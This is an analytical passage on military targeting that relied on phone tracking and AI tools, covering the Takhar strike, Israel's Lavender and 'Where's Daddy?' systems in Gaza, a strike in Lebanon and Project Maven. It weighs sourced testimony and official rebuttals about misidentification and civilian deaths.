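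General David Petraeus, who commanded the US and NATO forces, was even firmer. "We didn't think in this case, with respect, we knew," he told Grey and Edge, citing "days and days" of constant surveillance backed by other intelligence. Surveillance can show where a man goes and whom he meets, but it can't correct a mistake about his name unless somebody compares his actions with what each of the two men would be expected to do.

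An unnamed US official gave the documentary two more reasons: the man had been ordering attacks, and insurgents said after the strike that the Americans had killed their target. Orders given over the tracked phone would be strong evidence, but the military has not released any. The insurgents' remarks are weaker evidence, because a US official had given Amin's name to the press on the day of the strike and the insurgents may just have been repeating the news.

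The Taliban may also have replaced Amin. The Long War Journal (2010) reported that a raid the day after the strike captured a man who had become deputy shadow governor only a day earlier. The Taliban may have believed that Amin was dead, but ISAF's announcement of his death could have been the reason. ISAF was also confused about the succession, and its press release first named a different man as Amin's replacement.

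The military's explanation also varied. The Special Forces officers told Clark that Amin had acquired a SIM card and started calling himself Amanullah. US officials told Grey and Edge that Amanullah had led a double life and that his real name was Mohammad Amin. The second version accounts for the real Amanullah, but it can be true only if a well-known campaigner was also a Taliban deputy governor at the time and Semple met an impostor. The military may hold secret evidence that would change this assessment, but Clark's account is much more convincing on the public evidence.

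### The checks that nobody made

An analyst could have found out that Zabet Amanullah existed without a spy, by searching the local news for his name or asking an Afghan official who he was. He had appeared in the local media during the campaign, and Clark describes him as famous in the province and well known in the presidential palace. Police had escorted the convoy for part of its journey because the campaigners feared a Taliban attack.

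An extract from Clark's report in the Dutch blog post *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011) records a complaint by the provincial governor, Abdul Jabar Taqwa, that the Americans had attacked without informing the provincial authorities. The Americans might not have wanted to tell him because asking officials could have tipped off a real target, but that does not explain why nobody looked at election coverage.

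The analysts probably did not look up Zabet Amanullah's biography because they believed the name was only an alias. When Clark pressed the officers about the real man of that name, they said they had not been tracking a name but "targeting the telephones". They denied that they could have confused two people and called the technical evidence irrefutable. Clark found that they had acted with almost no human intelligence, such as reports from informants, that might have contradicted it. They also had time to check, if Dorrian was right that the tracking lasted nearly six months. But the extra months produced more data about the same phone, and the analysts read it all assuming that Amin was the user.

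The error also affected Amanullah's companions because, Clark writes, JSOC assumed everyone travelling with him was one of his fighters. ISAF pointed out that passengers had carried weapons, but this is poor evidence that they were Taliban, since the group had needed a police escort for protection against the Taliban. In her 2011 report, Clark asked US military lawyers to clarify whether being near someone on the target list was enough to turn a presumed civilian into a presumed combatant.

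### When a phone changes hands

Other testimony suggests that the unit's approach was not unusual. *The NSA’s Secret Role in the U.S. Assassination Program* (Scahill and Greenwald, 2014), an article in The Intercept, reported that US forces ordered strikes based on phone tracking without using informants to confirm the target's identity. Its main source was the anonymous former JSOC drone operator who had described targets swapping SIM cards and lending out phones. "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones," the operator said.

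The geographer Derek Gregory (2014), in *Killing the SIMs*, noted that this closely matched what the Special Forces officers had told Clark. The resemblance makes the anonymous account more credible, because the officers were defending a strike, whereas the drone operator was criticising the whole method. Brandon Bryant, The Intercept's named source, said drone crews knew little about where their intelligence came from. If so, they could hardly have questioned a SIM card's attribution.

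An NSA unit known as Geo Cell located phones for the military and the CIA. Its motto, quoted by Gregory, was "We Track 'Em, You Whack 'Em". The former JSOC operator said that the NSA also built a picture of each target's voice, friends, commander and subordinates, and that it was "not always correct". A person who fires based on that work has to trust that somebody in another organisation attached the right name to the number.

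Lending a phone causes a different kind of mistake from the one in Takhar. If a Taliban commander lends a phone to a cousin, the analysts have the right owner on file but the aircraft may kill the cousin. Somebody who knew the commander's face could prevent this by checking who was holding the phone just before the strike. The same is true when people shuffle SIM cards at a meeting, after which a number may stay with the wrong person for weeks.

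If Clark is right, Amanullah was carrying his own phone in Takhar, and better tracking would only have led the aircraft to him more accurately. A last check could have confirmed that the man in the car called himself Zabet Amanullah, but the analysts already expected that. To find the error, someone had to re-examine why the analysts had decided that the SIM card had passed to Amin.

### The reviews and the court case

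ISAF and the Afghan interior and defence ministries reviewed the strike together. Brigadier General Luigi Scollo, operations chief of ISAF Joint Command, led the team, so a senior coalition officer was assessing the coalition's own account. ISAF Joint Command published the findings ten days after the strike in *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010). The team was confident that Amin had been in the car and had died, but it could not rule out civilian casualties.

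The team had seen no campaign material on the outside of the car in the aircraft's video. Grey and Edge later found scraps of election posters at the scene. Scollo wondered aloud why "an election official or candidate was traveling with a known terrorist". The statement did not mention Amanullah or the possibility that the election official and the supposed terrorist were the same man.

ISAF answered publicly for the strike, but according to Clark, JSOC had ordered it under a separate American counter-terrorism mission, not under ISAF's mandate.

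Habib Rahman lost two brothers, two uncles and his father-in-law, Amanullah, in the strike. In August 2012, Common Dreams (2012) reported that he was challenging Britain's Ministry of Defence and its Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), a civilian police body, in a British court over their possible help with the American "kill list". This list, the Joint Prioritized Effects List, named people for capture or killing. A US Senate report had described SOCA working with the military against drug traffickers who financed the insurgency, and said that 50 of the list's 367 targets had links to both drug trafficking and the insurgency.

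Rahman's lawyers accepted that they did not know whether British information had contributed to the Takhar strike. SOCA denied any part in compiling the list, and in November 2013 a judge refused to let the case against it go to judicial review, finding "no sound evidential basis" for the claim. The case did make SOCA explain its rules, which required the agency's approval before anyone used its intelligence for military targeting. SOCA would not normally give that approval if the main aim was to kill. Gregory doubted that the rules were much of a safeguard, since commanders labelled nearly all such missions "kill or capture", and intelligence is hard to withdraw once it has gone into a target's file.

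Rahman was still pursuing a private claim against SOCA and the ministry in February 2014. The judicial review claim had concerned Britain's part in the list, so its dismissal did not settle whether American analysts had identified the right man. Clark noted that the US military had admitted mistakes in other cases, including the killing of an Afghan journalist in Uruzgan province, and that its honesty had helped the relatives. The military had still not accepted that it killed the wrong man in Takhar, so in its view nobody had made a mistake to answer for.

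## Lavender: scored lists and short reviews in Gaza, and phone tracking in Lebanon

The analysts behind the Takhar strike tracked one phone for months, whereas Israeli officers have described approving suspects in Gaza in about 20 seconds each, from a list compiled by software called Lavender. Lavender reportedly rated people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, much as SKYNET did in Pakistan. Nobody has linked a SKYNET score to a particular strike, but officers who used Lavender say that its scores led to thousands of bombings. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this and calls Lavender a database that assists analysts.

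Most of the public account comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published with the news site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel. All six said they had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They spoke anonymously, and the article identifies several by an initial.

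The officers often mentioned "junior operatives", meaning low-ranking members of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Israel was attacking these people. The junior operators who reviewed the software's output were Israeli soldiers.

### How Lavender reportedly scored people

In earlier wars, the officers said, the Israeli army bombed people in their family homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence that the person was senior, find the home and establish when the person was there. After 7 October the army extended the policy to every member of Hamas's military wing, and the list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands. B., whom +972 Magazine describes as a senior officer, said Israel did not know who the junior operatives were, because it had not routinely tracked them before the war.

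The army used Lavender to find them. Its developers gave it data on known members of the two groups, and it learned which features those members shared. It then looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rated almost everybody from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

Nobody has published Lavender's list of features. The best-known examples of such features come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book whose author, according to +972 Magazine, was the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a similar "target machine" but never mentions Lavender. Features that could raise a person's rating included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The machine would also use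 photographs, social media connections and battlefield information, so it would draw on much more than metadata. It is not known how much of a Lavender score came from phone records.

If Lavender did use features like these, the war would have weakened them, because frequent moves and new phones, which may have been unusual in peacetime, became common among civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that on 13 October 2023 Israel ordered all residents of northern Gaza to leave. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in a war.

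The training data had problems too. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers in the training data, though the source did not regard them as militants. Software trained on the calls of a rescue worker labelled as an operative will tend to give other rescue workers high scores.

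Evidence for this kind of scoring also comes from a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, not only from anonymous officers. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, identified only as "Col. Yoav", described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The colonel said the military had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads, and explained, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The machine may have been a forerunner of Lavender, which +972 Magazine reports the army developed for the war that began in 2023.

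B. said the system marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number "changed all the time" with the definition of a Hamas operative. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, the officers lowered the threshold for attack. When the definition was broader, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence staff, and B. thought it "a shame to waste bombs" on them.

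### "Where's Daddy?" and the family home

Bombing a person required a location as well as a name and a score. The officers said other software linked each person to a family house, which was easy to automate because nearly everyone in Gaza had one. Several tracking programs then followed thousands of people at once. One of them, "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when a targeted man came home, and the officer marked the house for bombing.

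Software therefore scored people, matched them to houses and detected when they returned, while humans approved the names, chose whom to track and authorised the strikes. Junior officers had real power over the tracking. One source described adding about 1,200 people to the system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. The source said that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision, and that high-ranking officers did not make such decisions.

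Human Rights Watch concluded that "Where's Daddy?" apparently relied on mobile phone location data. In its press release *Gaza*, it judged such data too inaccurate for military decisions, especially after the heavy damage to Gaza's communications network. When the nearest mast is down, a phone may connect to one farther away, which makes the phone's position harder to estimate.

Even an accurate alert shows only that a phone has reached a house, and the target may leave before the aircraft arrive. B. recalled the air force coming at 5 a.m. to bomb all the houses the officers had marked. +972 Magazine reported that on several occasions the air force bombed a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time.

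The choice of weapon made these mistakes worse. Three of the officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior operatives marked by Lavender, to save the more expensive guided ones. C., one of the three, said this usually meant destroying the whole house with everyone in it.

### Twenty seconds per name

B., who gave the fullest description of the review, told Abraham, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," and said he did dozens a day. He was checking that the target was a man. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so if the target was a woman, the machine had probably made a mistake. B. said it did not take long to tell a male voice from a female one, which suggests that the reviewers listened to recordings or live calls and did not rely on metadata alone.

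B. said that if the target was male, there was permission to bomb him, subject to an examination of the expected civilian deaths. B. felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

The check could expose only a few of the mistakes that the officers described:

| Possible mistake | Would checking for a male voice find it? | What might find it |
|---|---|---|
| A militant's wife now has his phone | Yes | – |
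| His son or brother now has his phone | No | Someone who knows the militant's voice |
| A police officer's calls resemble a militant's | No | Information about the man's job |
| A man has the same name and nickname as a militant | No | A date of birth or identity number |
| A militant's relative has many of the same contacts | No | Evidence of what the relative does |
| A man has left Hamas | No | Recent intelligence about him |

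B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". All of them would pass the check for a male voice. The check would not reliably exclude children either, since an older boy can sound like a man, and one source said Lavender had marked some minors.

B.'s figures suggest that the number of names does not fully explain why the reviews were so short. Sixty names at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. At five minutes each, they would have taken five hours, which still fits into a working day. At B.'s pace, one person could have reviewed the entire list of 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. B. may have had plenty of other work, and a full investigation of the pre-war kind would have taken far longer than five minutes per name, but the army could have made the reviews longer than 20 seconds if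 it had wanted to.

### What a 10% error rate means

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. The staff found Lavender 90% accurate, and the army then approved its widespread use.

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had marked 3,700 people by mistake. Unlike SKYNET's published error rates, Lavender's 90% accuracy figure is already a positive predictive value, the share of marked people who were correctly identified. Such a high figure is more believable in Gaza than in Pakistan because militants were much more common in Gaza. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham recalled a source who spoke of a suspected 40,000 Hamas militants, which would be about one resident in 58.

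Still, 3,700 is a rough figure. A sample of 300 people would leave a margin of error of about 2,500 to 5,000 wrong names. The result also applied only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. Suppose Lavender had marked 20,000 people at that threshold, 10% of them wrongly, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 people with weaker scores, 30% of them wrongly. Mistakes would rise from 2,000 to 7,100, or 19% of the longer list, but officers would still be quoting 10%.

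The biggest uncertainty is what the staff counted as correct. +972 Magazine reports that they measured accuracy in identifying somebody's "affiliation with Hamas". Hamas also governed Gaza, so it employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers. B. took the figure to mean that 10% of the targets did not belong to the military wing, but if the checkers accepted any affiliation with Hamas, the share of non-fighters was higher. Nobody has published how many civilian employees were among the "correct" names, so the percentages in the left-hand column are only examples:

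| Civilian employees among the "correct" names | Non-fighters among the 37,000 | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,700 | 10% |
| 10% | 7,030 | 19% |
| 20% | 10,360 | 28% |

One of Abraham's sources asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who used to belong to it, counts as an operative. A person has to answer this before anyone can measure the software's accuracy.

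The sample may also have missed the most common mistake. A reviewer could correctly confirm that a man belonged to Hamas, but the bomb could still kill his brother if the brother had the phone. If the test covered only the names, such cases would be in addition to the 10%.

Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 Israel attacked, so none of these figures is a count of people killed by mistake. B. said "we took out thousands of people". The officers' accounts of the timing also conflict. E., another of the six, said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If so, it ended at about the time the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists. But a different source said that a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades had entered Gaza, the tracking systems came to include everyone Lavender had marked. Abraham said on the podcast that the male-only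 check remained the sole supervision for many months. The officers may have served in different places at different times, but their disagreement leaves it very unclear how many strikes began with a Lavender score.

### Who set the limits

The reviewer's 20 seconds came after a series of decisions by other people. The officers and Col. Yoav described them as follows:

| Decision | Who reportedly made it |
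|---|---|
| To treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target at home | The army, after 7 October |
| Which people to use as training examples | The data science team |
| Where to set the score threshold | Unit 8200's AI centre, according to Col. Yoav's lecture; officers attacked at lower scores when targets ran short |
| To accept Lavender's lists without checking the raw intelligence | The army, about two weeks into the war |
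| How many civilians a strike could kill | The army, with the approval of its international law department |
| Whom to add to the tracking systems | Sometimes relatively low-ranking officers |
| Whether the person was male | The reviewer |

One source said the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative was 20, and another said it was 15. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, which made it hard to attack a man at home with his whole family, and later rose again. A., who served in a target operation room, said officers could accept 20 deaths "even without special permission". Gersten, the retired American officer, had needed a general's approval for 15 civilian deaths.

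The limits for senior commanders were much higher. One source said the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to reach Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, on 17 October 2023. D., another intelligence source, recalled a separate limit for each rank, such as battalion or brigade commander.

Automation bias does not fully explain the short reviews. These officers said they knew about the 10% error rate, and that their superiors had essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said. Even a reviewer who distrusted every score would have had no instruction to look further and no obvious reason to reject a male target. B said superiors also shouted at the officers for more targets. The policy explains most of what the officers described, and laboratory experiments on deference would not capture it because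 their participants are free to overrule the machine.

Bias may still have contributed. B. recalled that the reviewers did extra checks at first but dropped them after finding that Lavender was right most of the time. He also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Grieving soldiers may well make worse decisions than software, but if a machine makes killing easier for the person approving it, that is a reason not to rely on that person as a safeguard. Another officer defended the practice by saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that the army had to live with the margin of error.

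### The Israeli military's reply

When The Guardian published its own account of the officers' testimony, the IDF sent the newspaper a statement saying that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed targets. According to the statement, analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and IDF directives, and staff had to assess the expected civilian harm for each one. The IDF rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that most of its air-dropped munitions were precision-guided.

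Nadav Shoshani, an IDF spokesman, said that an intelligence officer and a field commander had to approve every target, as Schrader reported in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (2024). Schrader found it unclear what distinction Shoshani was drawing between the database and a target list. Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets.

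The IDF said in its statement that it did not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with Col. Yoav's earlier talk in Tel Aviv, where he described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants, because such a ranking is a prediction. He also said that "people of flesh and blood" made the final decisions, which agrees with the IDF's position on who decides.

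The rest of the statement mainly describes what IDF directives require, whereas the officers described what they did, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott, a war crimes researcher, uses this difference to reconcile them. The military may be right about what the tools were for and how the process should work, and the officers may be right that hurried commanders turned a research aid into a means of approving targets. Elliott also notes that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second review.

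As evidence of haste, Elliott cites Israeli announcements that aircraft struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for this work at any one time. If they had reviewed every target, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target. Some of the targets were probably known rocket sites that the military had validated before the war. The strikes also came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, so they are evidence of the general pace rather than of how anyone used Lavender.

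Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a published reply that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target file, and that intelligence and operations staff should work closely together. Cox also warned against relying on unnamed sources, and thought it equally reasonable to conclude that the IDF had used technology to improve its targeting and reduce the risk to civilians. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, describe the software's output as "very preliminary" and say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine it later. Those later checks could have stopped some bad strikes, but they would have done little for a misidentified man unless somebody reviewed the reasons for marking him, and the officers said that no rule required this.

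RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, concluded that the IDF had used the tools more for speed than for accuracy. It added that outsiders could not fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opened its systems to inspection. So far the IDF has released neither the accuracy test nor the reviewers' instructions, either of which would help to settle the matter.

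### What "NAZA" adds

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor presented "NAZA", a documentary about Israel's targeting in Gaza, at the Venice Film Festival. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Over three years they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities (Abraham and Szor, 2026, *‘NAZA’*).

The film describes surveillance that goes well beyond metadata. Balmer reported in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026) that officers spoke of a system that drew on thousands of hacked mobile phones. They said that the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, could be enough to trigger an air strike. Those words would be better evidence that a man was in the house than the location of a phone he might have lent to somebody, but they would not help establish whether he was a militant.

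Another officer told the directors that in hundreds of cases he had listened to a family at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and then cleared the bombing. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." He evidently knew who else was in the house, so excessive trust in a machine does not explain what he did. His testimony supports the view that the policy mattered more than the operators' psychology.

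The National (2026) quotes an interviewee who said of the permitted deaths that "Twenty Naza became a benchmark", and who remembered approval for up to 500 civilian deaths in an attack on one target.

The IDF has disputed the film in several statements. In the first, it said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were, and that junior soldiers could not know about some of what they discussed. It repeated that only humans select and approve targets. In i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official then described the targeting process. An analyst gathers intelligence, and a different intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate the target. Operational staff plan the strike, lawyers review the plan and a commander decides. Staff check again just before the attack, and a separate unit assesses the results. The official said the film's interviewees had worked only at the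 first stage.

If that is true, it limits what they could know about the final death estimates. An analyst might see a high figure and never learn that planners had reduced it by choosing another weapon or time. It does less to rebut their account of how the military identified people, because that happens in the first two stages. The official had not seen the whole film and relied partly on press coverage and viewers' accounts.

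The official also thought that one interviewee had confused permission to kill a certain number of civilians with an *authorisation threshold* like the American cut-off value, above which a more senior commander must approve the strike. The difference can be small for the officers running a strike. If nobody senior has to approve an attack expected to kill 20 people or fewer, they can accept up to 20 deaths without asking anyone. They would still have to judge whether each attack was worth the expected deaths, but A. had told Abraham in 2024 that this judgment "did not exist" in practice.

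On 1 October the IDF issued a seven-point rebuttal, which Ben Kimon quoted in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026). It said that binding directives had never automatically authorised strikes putting a fixed number of civilians at risk, and that the military had never approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number". The allegation of such a strike rests on an anonymous recollection, and neither side has produced a document about the strike.

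Directors Abraham and Szor conclude from the testimony that killing civilians was the purpose of the strikes. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* raises a different objection, that estimating civilian deaths in advance does not prove this, since an army that wants to limit them must estimate them too. This is a fair point about the estimates, but the directors rely more on what officers said they did with them, and on remarks that the objective was to destroy.

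### Looking for independent confirmation

The film is not an independent source for the Lavender story. Abraham wrote the first report and co-directed the film, and he and Szor say that some of the film's interviews had already appeared in their earlier investigations. Some of the six officers in the 2024 report may therefore be among the 24 soldiers in the 2026 film. La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026), the festival's entry for the film, lists The Guardian as a producer. The newspaper's Lavender article used the same six officers' testimony, which +972 Magazine and Local Call had shared with it, so Schrader's remark that The Guardian had "confirmed" the report needs some caution.

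Abraham said on the podcast that when he has testimony but no documents, he wants at least three sources for a claim, and often four or five. Several officers described the male-only check, but the 20-second figure, which nearly every later account repeats, came from B. alone.

Other parts of the story have better outside support. Col. Yoav's lecture confirms that the military ranked people and set a threshold, and the IDF accepts that Lavender exists. Abraham said that The New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20 civilians for a low-ranking militant. Responding to the newspaper's reporting, the IDF acknowledged an "immediate adjustment of the relevant operational regulations" early in the war. But it justified the change partly by the close-quarters fighting that small units faced, so the admission only weakly supports a particular limit on air strikes.

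### Ahmad Turmus, killed in Lebanon

Israel has also used phone tracking against Hezbollah, the armed Lebanese group and political movement. On 16 February 2026, during a ceasefire, an Israeli strike killed Ahmad Turmus, 62, near his family's house in the southern Lebanese village of Talloosah. *Inside Israel's AI targeting system*, a Los Angeles Times article (Bulos, 2026), reconstructs the case from interviews with relatives.

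Turmus had turned off his smartphone the day before and left it at home while he went to a municipal meeting in another village. Soon after he came back and turned it on, an Israeli officer called and asked in Arabic whether he wanted to die with those around him or alone. He answered "Alone," told his family to leave him, and refused their pleas to escape in disguise. He then drove off in his car, and two missiles hit it less than 30 seconds later.

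Bulos writes that an algorithm "eventually picked him", but also that it is unclear what moved Turmus from surveillance to the kill list. The evidence for the different parts of the story varies a great deal:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Israel deliberately killed Turmus | Israel acknowledged it |
| An officer phoned him first | Relatives who were there |
| He was a liaison between Hezbollah and the villagers | His family and Bulos; Israel said he worked on "military and financial matters" |
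| Drones had recorded his face, car and home | An anonymous AI specialist thought it probable |
| Drones imitated a phone mast to track his phone | The same specialist described it as something they could have done |
| Software scored him as a threat | Inference from how such systems generally work |

Turmus's family said a drone had been circling above him all day. The Israelis may have located him without tracking his phone, and used it only to speak to him. The timing of the call fits that explanation as well as it fits an automatic alert.

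Turmus answered the phone himself, so there was little doubt about who was holding it. The dispute is over his work, rather than over the dead man's identity as in Takhar. Relatives said that he was a former fighter who had moved to an administrative role, and that during the ceasefire he had been coordinating repair workers and civil defence crews. Israel said that he was helping to rebuild Hezbollah's "terrorist infrastructure".

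Phone records would be a poor way to decide between those descriptions, because a liaison has to call Hezbollah members whether they are discussing water pipes or weapons storage. One of the man's sons, a Hezbollah fighter, had been killed in early 2024, and another had been injured when Israel detonated the group's pagers that September, so his family contacts could also have looked suspicious. Vasja Badalič, a criminologist who has studied targeting based on metadata, told Bulos that software can mistake relatives and people who work in finance or propaganda for combatants because their communication patterns are similar.

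Turmus's family said he never bothered to change phones, because the Israelis already knew him. The Israelis may have known him from informants, intercepted calls or years of ordinary surveillance. If so, an analyst could have put him on the list without a score from such a system.

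## Project Maven: strikes in which the software's part is hard to trace

Nobody outside the Israeli military knows whether a software score put Ahmad Turmus on a target list. The software's role is also unclear in several American strikes in which the military used, or may have used, a set of tools called Maven. US officials have praised Maven for producing targets quickly. But when a strike has killed civilians, outsiders have struggled to find out what the software did, and in one case the military told reporters that it did not know either.

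### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to develop *computer vision*, software that recognises objects in images and video. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, later took it over. The name Maven also refers to the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American software company Palantir that shows the algorithms' results alongside other intelligence. Google was the project's first technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place, as Shabibi recounts in *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars.

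The system first *fuses* feeds from drones, satellites, radar and text so that an operator can see them together. Computer vision algorithms then search the images for vehicles, buildings and people. They typically draw a box around each object, add a label and a confidence score, and leave out anything below a threshold. An operator reviews the result and decides whether to put it forward as a target. The platform then passes the target to the people who check it, choose a weapon and approve the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which turns hours or days of work into minutes.

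Maven's computer vision finds objects, whereas SKYNET scored people by their phone data. Maven can correctly identify a truck on a road without indicating who is driving it. The two functions could overlap, because Shabibi lists pattern-of-life analysis among Maven's purposes, and a platform that combines many feeds could include phone data. But no published account of the Maven strikes discussed here mentions scoring people for membership of an armed group.

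Maven also often misidentifies objects. It correctly identified about 60% of them, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Newer versions may well do better.

Maven's attraction is that it speeds up approvals. One operator told Bloomberg in 2024 that it made it possible to sign off 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Other people may already have examined those targets, so each one may have received more scrutiny than that. But two minutes was already short, and the faster pace left even less reason to rely on the person signing off to catch earlier mistakes.

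Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) includes much larger figures from Vice Admiral Whitworth, then the NGA's director. Whitworth said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. He also said that a team of 20 using Maven at Fort Bragg had outperformed the targeting cell of 2,000 people for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

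### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, killed in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, was standing a few metres away, according to his family, and the blast killed him. His brother Anmar identified the remains.

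US officials have since made a series of statements about that night. Most appear in the joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent. The late-2024 admission comes from The Independent's own article, which Newswav republished as *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

| Date | Official statement |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), says Maven's algorithms helped to identify the targets |
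| Late 2024 | A civilian harm report finds it "more likely than not" that two civilians died |
| January 2025 | A letter offers condolences to al-Rawi's family without describing the strike |
| Summer 2025 | A Pentagon review admits one civilian casualty |
| 2026 | A CENTCOM spokesperson says there is "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting |
| 2026, in a further statement | The spokesperson says CENTCOM has "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore described |

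The last two statements are hard to reconcile. To rule out AI, investigators would have had to find the file on this target, and anyone with that file should be able to check whether the target was one of the 85. A likely explanation is that the investigators never looked into the software, and the spokesperson took their silence about AI as a sign that nobody had used it. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets. If this one was typical, "no indication" is very weak evidence that AI was not used.

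Moore's statement is stronger evidence because she made it the same month, before the military had accepted that the strikes killed anyone by mistake. But she was describing the operation as a whole when she told Bloomberg, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," so her statement doesn't show whether an algorithm found this particular car.

Even if it did, the algorithm may not have made the mistake that killed al-Rawi. He seems to have been a bystander, and US forces may have hit the car they intended to hit. In that case, the failure was in checking who was nearby or estimating civilian deaths, and a perfect detector would not have prevented his death. Alternatively, Maven or an analyst may have picked out the wrong car. The military has published nothing that shows which happened.

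Airwars thinks this may be the first time any military has acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. That depends on whether Moore's admission about the software and the Pentagon's admission about the death concern the same strike, which CENTCOM now says it can't confirm. Anmar al-Rawi said the family had received no compensation from the US military.

### Barisha, Syria

The software's part is clearer in an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, although it emerged only seven years later. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm worker called Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander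 called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

Maven's role became public only in 2026, in journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The US military had rejected Barakat's claim, and it never released the results of a second review it opened after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR.

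On this account, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle. The commander, or someone advising the commander, had to decide that the people in it were a threat. Yet the helicopters might never have attacked without the detection. Software can therefore contribute to a wrongful killing while working as its makers intended, and the Barisha detection would pass an accuracy test.

The detection may also have made the van look more suspicious than it was, since it came during a raid and from a system for finding enemy vehicles. But Shabibi does not describe what the commander saw or how long the decision took, so this is only a guess.

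### Did civilian deaths in Somalia rise because of Maven?

One way around the secrecy is to compare many strikes from before and after the military started using the software. Airwars tried this for Somalia, where Manson says Maven arrived in December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces. Shabibi published the results in November 2026, and they also appeared in The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. The deaths per strike and the changes in the last column are calculated from those figures.

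| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 times |

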